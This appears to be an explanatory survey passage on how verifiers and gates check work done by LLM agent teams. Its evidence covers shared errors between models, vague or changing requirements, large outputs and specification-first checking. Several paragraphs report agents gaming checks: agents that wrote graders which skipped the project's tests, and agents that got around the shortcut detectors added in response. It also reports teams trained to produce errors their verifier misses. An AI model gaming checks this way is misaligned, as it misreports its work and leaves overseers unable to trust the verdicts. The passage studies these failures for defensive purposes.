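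The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) rates the certainty of this finding as very low because nobody has independently replicated it. The study is also only indirect evidence about a final gate, which checks the finished result rather than each step. But it identifies a condition that applies to both kinds of check: a refusal improves the work only if the agent can fix the problem. For a weak team, a gate may mostly turn false claims of completion into acknowledged failures, which the success rate would not show.

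Checking fewer steps is much cheaper. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score a coding agent's next action. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks the best. On 500 software repairs, an agent using MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.47% without a verifier and 77.20% with this one. The verifier compared alternatives at only 3.43% of steps and raised the cost by 9%. When the agent's own model compared alternatives at every step, the agent solved 75.27% at 3.35 times the original cost.

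The gain of 1.73 points is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. The cost difference is more convincing, although it treats the small verifier as free to run. In a preliminary test, Zou and colleagues compared different times to check. Checking only in the closing phase of a task, about 4% of steps, gave the highest success rate of any verifier in that test (76.6%), while checking every fifth step gave 75.0%. Each figure comes from one run, but they give some support to concentrating the checks just before an agent finishes. SWE-VERIFIER chooses between actions and does not decide whether to accept the final result.

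### When the worker and the verifier share mistakes

A verifier's false acceptance rate depends on whose mistakes it checks. If the lead and the verifier use the same model, the errors that reach the gate are often ones that model is likely to accept. If this raises the false acceptance rate a from 0.2 to 0.5, the share of accepted work that is wrong rises from 12.9% to 27.0% in the example above.

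In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's own accuracy. For the first row of the table, the gain would be 87.1% − 60%, or 27.1 points. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of a different model family. The more a solver's answers resembled the verifier's own, the more often the verifier accepted wrong ones. Training the models to reason made them better at checking other families' answers but worse at checking their own.

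*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models favor their own wrong answers, separately from general leniency. Six small models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had given them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own, after adjusting for each verifier's leniency and how convincing each model's errors were. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not fix this, because the model repeated the same error in 79% of cases.

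Using a different model as the verifier helps, but its errors still aren't independent of the worker's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. More accurate models also make more similar errors, so the best candidates for worker and verifier may share more mistakes than weaker ones. Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth only about two independent votes, and that the best single judge did better than the panel's majority vote.

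A reviewer that uses a different model from the author's can also introduce new mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) examined 1,995 false alarms from such reviewers and used a keyword search to attribute 9.4% of them to the reviewer's own training. In most of those cases, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. The reviewer's competence also matters. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own failing programs and broke 6 working ones, but its reviews of Claude's programs did more harm than good.

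Execution evidence can remove the correlation between the two models' errors if it decides the verdict. Jin and colleagues tried turning each disputed answer into a specific visual question, which a fresh session answered without seeing the competing answers. This caught 23.9% of the false acceptances and wrongly overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. Counting the shop's orders in the database should work better because a query returns the same number whichever model runs it, though the models can still agree on the wrong query.

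### Training a team on the gate's verdicts

So far, a and b have described a verifier the team has not learned to exploit. If developers train the team by rewarding work that the verifier accepts, the team can learn to produce errors the verifier misses, which raises a. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites research finding that, in such training, verifiers that apply fixed rules refuse more correct answers as the trained model gets stronger, while verifiers that are themselves models are vulnerable to gaming.

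Agents can also game a verifier when they write it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on its family of open models, describes an agent that built coding tasks for training and the programs to grade them. Each grader had to fail the original code and pass a reference solution. In early runs, the agent often met this requirement with graders that did not run the project's tests. The team added automatic checks for known shortcuts, but agents found ways around those too. The team then added a model that reads each grader's code and execution record to confirm that real tests determine the result.

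For science tasks, the K2 Team also submitted empty, wrong, malformed and incomplete answers to every grader and required a score of zero for each. A second model, with no shared context, reviewed the finished task. The team also found the opposite error: when the grader and the reference solution contained the same mistake, the grader rejected every correct answer, and the task looked impossibly hard. A developer could test a gate for the shop the same way, by submitting an empty database, a copy with one year missing and a migration known to be correct.

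Even a verifier that cannot be fooled gives a poor training signal for the members of a team. The K2 Team recorded runs in which a lead could hand bounded pieces of a coding task to subagents. The task's tests checked only the final result, and each subagent's record got the same label as that result. This labeled 1,349 of the 2,133 subagent records correct, though nobody had checked the subagents' work separately. The effect was probably small, because the K2 Team kept both correct and incorrect records, and its only stated use of the label was to allow more consecutive tool errors in the correct ones. In reinforcement learning, the same label would determine what the model learns to repeat.

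Suppose a task needs four subagents, and the result is correct only if all four do good work. If each independently does good work 90% of the time, the team succeeds in 66% of runs. In the failed runs, 71% of the subagents did good work, but a whole-task verdict would penalise them all. The opposite problem arises when the lead repairs a bad part, because the subagent that produced it still shares the reward. Researchers call working out which subagents deserve reward or penalty "credit assignment".

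One solution is to train only the lead and leave the subagents unchanged, so that the verdict can change only the lead's decisions. However, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the subagents' existing skills then limit the team's gains. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains both. The lead gets credit for the team's result, while a judge rates each subagent's contribution. A helpful subagent receives no penalty when the team fails, and a harmful one receives no reward when the team succeeds. If the judge is unsure, the subagent gets the team's result. The judge's rating is a check on one part of the work, and because it is used for training, a mistaken or biased judge will reinforce the wrong behavior here too.

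*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) judges only the final outcome, not the parts. For each task, it samples several ways to split the work and, for each split, several plans for how the agents should collaborate. It compares plans under the same split to find which collaboration works better, and averages their results to measure how good the split is. Averaging reduces the effect of random errors in the verdicts, but not of consistent ones. If the verifier always misses downtime, splits that take the shop offline will keep earning full reward. Developers who train on a verifier's verdicts should therefore use a different check for the gate and keep that check's verdicts out of training.

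## When the task is too large or too vague for one verifier

Even an accurate verifier that agents can't game can still be unable to do its job, because it needs to know what the user wants and inspect enough of the work to tell whether the user got it. Both are easy in the shop's case because its request has only a few conditions and database queries can check most of them. Other users start with a rough idea, change it as they see results, and receive more files than one agent can read. If no verifier can check such work against the original task, the gate is useful only for small, well-described jobs.

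### Stated, implied and changed requirements

A vague task usually mixes requirements that the user stated, requirements that the user took for granted, and later changes. A verifier has to look for them in different places:

| Kind of requirement | In the shop's case | Where a verifier can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | No more than five minutes of downtime | The user's first message |
| Implied | Keep the old database until the shop has confirmed the copy | The user's files, standing rules and ordinary practice |
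| Changed later | Leave out orders that customers cancelled | The user's later messages, read in order |

*OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai et al., 2026) tested agents on 100 long office tasks. In one, GPT-5.4 had to fill in an insurance form from five supporting files and email it. The agent entered only two of the files. It then typed the email's subject in the address field, attached nothing and never sent the message. A verifier could tell from the request alone that three files were missing. The request only implied the attachments, so a verifier that listed just the stated requirements could overlook them.

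GPT-5.4, the best of the eight agents tested, completed only 11.5% of the tasks from start to finish, compared with 82.6% for people. Agents often skipped final steps that did not belong to any single file or receipt, such as filling in a summary. In a team, a lead that writes one brief per file can easily leave these steps out.

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) built 205 tests of requirements that users expect an assistant to meet but never state. For example, a request to delete old documents to free up space does not cover active projects or files without a backup. GPT-5.2-pro, the best of 16 models, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tests. This result is weak evidence of how often agents miss such requirements in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tests that at least one leading model had failed.

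A verifier that reads only the request has the same problem, because the request does not mention backups. It also has to read the user's files and earlier messages. But a verifier that is allowed to add requirements can also invent them, and then it will reject good work. In the gate described earlier, the verifier quotes the user's words behind each requirement. For an implied requirement, it could instead cite a file, a standing rule or an earlier message, and treat any requirement without a source as a suggestion.

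Changes to a task are hard to follow because a new message can replace one requirement and leave the others in place. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tests coding agents in changing projects. When the user revises the goal, the agent has to follow the new goal and still meet every earlier requirement that still applies.

*Take It From Here* (Wang, Fu et al., 2026) tested whether models can work out which requirements currently apply. Each model received a project's earlier messages, about 190 on average, and a new request, then listed the requirements that the request involved, with their current details. In the 312 cases with enough information to proceed, none of the six combinations of model and harness ever got the list completely right, even when the model received only the ten or so relevant messages. A single wrong detail made a list count as wrong, and a verifier might still reach the right verdict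 from a slightly faulty list. But giving a verifier the full message log does not guarantee that it will correctly identify the user's current requirements.

For 37 of the requests, Wang and colleagues also gave agents the correct list and had them change the project. The project still built in 96.4% of runs and kept its earlier behaviour in 91.0%, but the requested change worked in only 9.0%. A gate that checked only the build and the earlier behaviour would have wrongly accepted at least 79% of the runs.

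The verifier should also get the messages themselves, not a summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes an agent that was told to plan a rollback of live software but not carry it out. Runs of this task took the same first two steps and diverged only after the harness compressed the conversation and the instruction not to carry out the rollback was lost.

### Asking, agreeing in advance, or leaving a point undecided

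When a request leaves something open, the team can ask the user, but this works only if the agent asks about the right things. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) describes an agent that interviews users about the software they want. It drew out 74% of their unstated requirements about interaction, 64% of those about content and 55% of those about style. Two simpler agents found almost none of the style requirements. Even a good interview can therefore leave the verifier with an incomplete list of requirements.

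The team can also write the acceptance conditions before work begins, as Sun and colleagues' verifier does, and ask the user to approve them. The shop's owner can correct a misreading more easily in a short list than in a finished database, though the list will leave out any conditions that nobody has thought of yet.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, built 61 coding tasks in which the user adds requirements during the work. They sorted these later requirements into 147 groups. Earlier requests pointed towards 42 groups but determined the exact behaviour for only 16. Another 85 depended on new information from the user or on a discovery not available earlier. A verifier working from the earlier requests could therefore have written exact conditions for about one in nine of the groups.

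Across 12 models, agents completed 40.3% of the tasks when they received the whole specification at once, 51.6% when the same requirements arrived in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported faults. The agents in the staged runs had more turns, so the comparison does not show that complete specifications do harm. Working in stages has its own risk, since 11.4% of the requirements that had passed failed a later check. If the user adds conditions during the work, the verifier has to recheck the old ones each time.

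Parts of a task may still be ambiguous when the work is checked. Suppose the shop never said whether "all past orders" includes cancelled ones, and the lead left them out. The verifier can find exactly which orders are missing, but it can't determine from any query whether the shop wants them. The verdict "not shown" would be wrong, because the evidence is complete and only the meaning of the request is unclear. The gate needs another verdict, "undecided", which goes to the user with an explanation of what the team did and what the alternative would be.

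A verifier that often uses this verdict hands the job back to the user. Wang and colleagues judged that 37 of their 349 requests (10.6%) lacked critical information. This suggests that most requests would not need the verdict, although their sample may not be typical. A question before the work starts is worth the interruption when a wrong guess would be hard to reverse, such as deleting the old database. If the user can easily settle a point by looking at the result, the team can make a choice and report the point as undecided.

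### Keeping track of many conditions

A clear request can still contain more conditions than an agent keeps track of. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave search agents 215 questions whose answers had to satisfy at least three independent conditions. They called an answer "underverified" if the agent's searches had contradicted a condition or never established it. The most accurate agent gave underverified answers to 52.1% of the questions, and the worst to 94.9%. The most accurate agent's answer was correct but still underverified on 19.1% of the questions.

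Ko and colleagues call the underlying mistake "illusory completion", in which the agent treats the task as finished while some conditions are unresolved. Agents asserted without evidence that a condition held, overlooked evidence against it, repeated searches that found nothing new, or stopped without considering the condition at all.

They then added a ledger that marked each condition as satisfied, refuted or unknown for every candidate answer. A model updated the ledger after each step and showed it to the agent. With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%, and underverified answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8%. Making the agent search longer reduced underverified answers almost as much, to 52.9%, but raised accuracy only to 41.3%. Two other agents gained 5.1 and 2.2 points of accuracy from the ledger.

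The gain in accuracy is better evidence than the result for underverified answers, because GPT-5 judged accuracy. The same gpt-oss-120b model both kept the ledger and decided which answers were underverified, so an agent guided by the ledger would tend to do well on that measure. The result supports giving each condition its own verdict, as the gate does, and suggests that the lead should see the list during the work. However, the questions stated all the conditions, so the test did not cover implied ones.

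### When the output is too large to read

Suppose a verifier can read c tokens and the output is longer than that. Several verifiers then have to read a part each, and another has to combine their reports. If each report takes s tokens, the top verifier can read c/s of them, so two levels can cover an output of up to

c × (c/s) = c²/s tokens

With c = 500,000 and s = 2,000, this is 125 million tokens. At roughly ten tokens a line, a program of 700,000 lines has about seven million tokens, so two levels are more than enough.

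The top verifier reads the part verifiers' reports instead of the output. It computes V(T, R), where R is the set of reports, and R contains only what the part verifiers thought worth reporting. The top verifier can therefore miss problems in how the parts fit together, just as separate checks of each part can.

What the part verifiers need to report depends on the requirement. If the shop forbids storing card numbers, the whole system complies when every part does, so the top verifier needs only the verdicts. Downtime adds up across the parts, so each report has to give the minutes of downtime. To catch the confusion between cents and euros, each report has to include the unit, which the part verifiers will give only if someone thought to ask for it. Whoever splits the verification therefore has to foresee how the parts might conflict, just as the lead did when splitting the work. Having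 a verifier at each level of the plan, as in Afoud and Wu's design, makes it more likely that someone will ask, but does not guarantee it.

This regress affects only requirements that someone has to check by reading. A query can count the orders for each year in a database too large to read, and a test order goes through the whole system however much code it contains. A whole-task verifier should start with such checks and split only the remaining reading. It can also read a random sample, which will probably catch common faults but miss rare ones. If 5% of 3,648 files are faulty, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, but the chance falls to 1.6% if only one file is faulty.

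Researchers were interested in splitting up oversight long before agent teams became products. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes as breaking a hard evaluation into simpler problems that people can supervise and recombine. Factored cognition is the related idea that people can do complex reasoning as many small subtasks, which AI systems then learn to do. In an early success in 2021, researchers used human feedback to train a model to summarise whole books by summarising sections and combining the summaries. Later work has studied debates in which AI systems split an argument into smaller claims, and the conditions that keep these debates reliable when a debater obscures the argument.

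When a task is split, the original question can get lost. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini divide questions into subtasks and pass those it was unsure about to people. On the questions where the model was least confident, this raised accuracy by 10 to 25 points on three datasets with separable problems but made no difference on three datasets about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about and not whether the AI was being deceptive. The sample was small, at 191 questions.

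A follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), had the model state the overall objective and explain how each subtask was relevant. People answered 64.5% of questions correctly with this help and 62.5% without it. On the questions the model got wrong, however, their accuracy was 21.8% with help and 36.2% without. The study was not designed to establish that the help caused the difference. One possible reason is that the model had already filled in most of the answers, so people mainly reviewed its work. A verifier checking one part should therefore know the original task and reach its own findings before seeing anyone else's.

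### Checking against a frozen specification

Another way to manage a large task is to turn the request into a detailed specification and check the work against that. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a change to a 717,725-line program. The program stopped an AI request when the user closed the panel showing it. Abenhaïm wanted the request to keep running and the panel to show it intact when reopened. No existing test covered the new behaviour, so Abenhaïm had no "oracle", a test or reference that separates right results from wrong ones.

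An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol did the work in these steps:

1. It analysed the request and wrote a specification. Abenhaïm confirmed the scope and skimmed the specification.
2. In 14 passes, new sessions of the agent compared the specification with the existing code and made about 85 corrections. The planned change grew from 110 files to 160. The last pass found nothing, and Abenhaïm froze the specification.
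3. The agent wrote the code, which Abenhaïm did not review.
4. In 17 passes, new sessions compared the code with the frozen specification and made 116 corrections. They stopped after two passes in a row had found nothing.

Abenhaïm did not run the program until then. It behaved as specified in that session and in about thirty later ones, and the existing unit tests still passed. The change affected 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430. The fifth verification pass made only 2 corrections, but the fifteenth made 10, so stopping at the first low count would have left many defects in place.

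One success shows that the method can work, but not how often. If one session in fifty exposed a bug, thirty sessions in a row would still expose none about 55% of the time. Two passes that found nothing are also limited evidence, because both used the same model and could have missed the same defect. Abenhaïm's company makes the agent, and the method was not compared with another. Abenhaïm acknowledges these limits and has published the session logs.

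Even a single case could show more if it had an oracle. Abenhaïm contrasts the project with one in which up to 64 Claude agents translated Bun, a JavaScript tool, into another programming language. The translated program had to pass Bun's existing test suite, which contained a million checks.

The verification also had a gap, since no pass compared anything with the original task, T. The 17 passes computed V(S, O), where S is the specification, and the 14 earlier passes compared S with the existing code. If the specification had left out the stop button Abenhaïm asked for, all 31 passes could have missed the omission. Only Abenhaïm's own involvement, before and after the work, connected the result to the request. This was enough for a developer who knew the program well, but few shop owners could check the final 55-page specification.

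A simple remedy would be for a verifier to compare the specification with the request, V(T, S), before the user freezes the specification. Both documents fit in one context window even when the code does not. If S covers everything in T and O satisfies S, then O satisfies T, so splitting the check this way does not create a gap like the one between parts. Either verdict can still be wrong, and the user must reopen the specification if the requirements change.

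### Giving every coordinator the original task

A team can show the original task to every agent that directs a part, instead of relying on one document. This helps keep exact values, field names and formats from getting lost as agents paraphrase them, a problem that *DevicesWorld* (2026) describes in teams working across several devices. *HTN-Orchestrate* takes this approach and also gives the original task to verifiers within its subtasks, which list each requirement as answered or missing.

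The system's developers compared it with a single agent and an ordinary team, all using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The scores are out of 100:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Ordinary team | *HTN-Orchestrate* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 73.9 | 87.3 | 89.7 |
| FrontierScience-Research (open-ended science) | 25.0 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad (competition science) | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
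| SUPERChem (chemistry) | 65.2 | 68.8 | 73.4 |
| PRL-Bench (physics research) | 36.1 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

It came first on all five, although it beat the ordinary team on FrontierScience-Research by only two of 60 questions. The results do not show that sharing the original task caused the higher scores, because the system also waits for earlier results before splitting later subtasks, uses several workers on each subtask, and can start again with a new plan. Removing these features one at a time lowered the score by 1.5 to 2.5 points on 200 questions, but no test removed the original task. Some coordinators may not even have received it, because a list of inputs in the paper's appendix gives them only the objective of their own subtask.

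Repeating a short question adds little input, but repeating a long request would add much more. In the web-search test, the coordinators made about 22 decisions per question on average, and the harness supplied the full context for each one. A request of 50,000 tokens would therefore add about 1.1 million input tokens, not counting the workers. Reusing stored text can reduce the price, but the request still takes up space in every coordinator's context window. For a very large task, each coordinator could instead receive a short list of the conditions that apply to everyone, with the full request in a file it can open.

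Even when a coordinator knows the whole task, the combined work still needs a check at the end, because a limit such as the shop's five minutes of downtime applies to all the parts together. In *HTN-Orchestrate*, the agent that combines the results also checks that the answer contains everything the user asked for. It can report unresolved requirements, but no separate verifier has to approve the answer before the user receives it.
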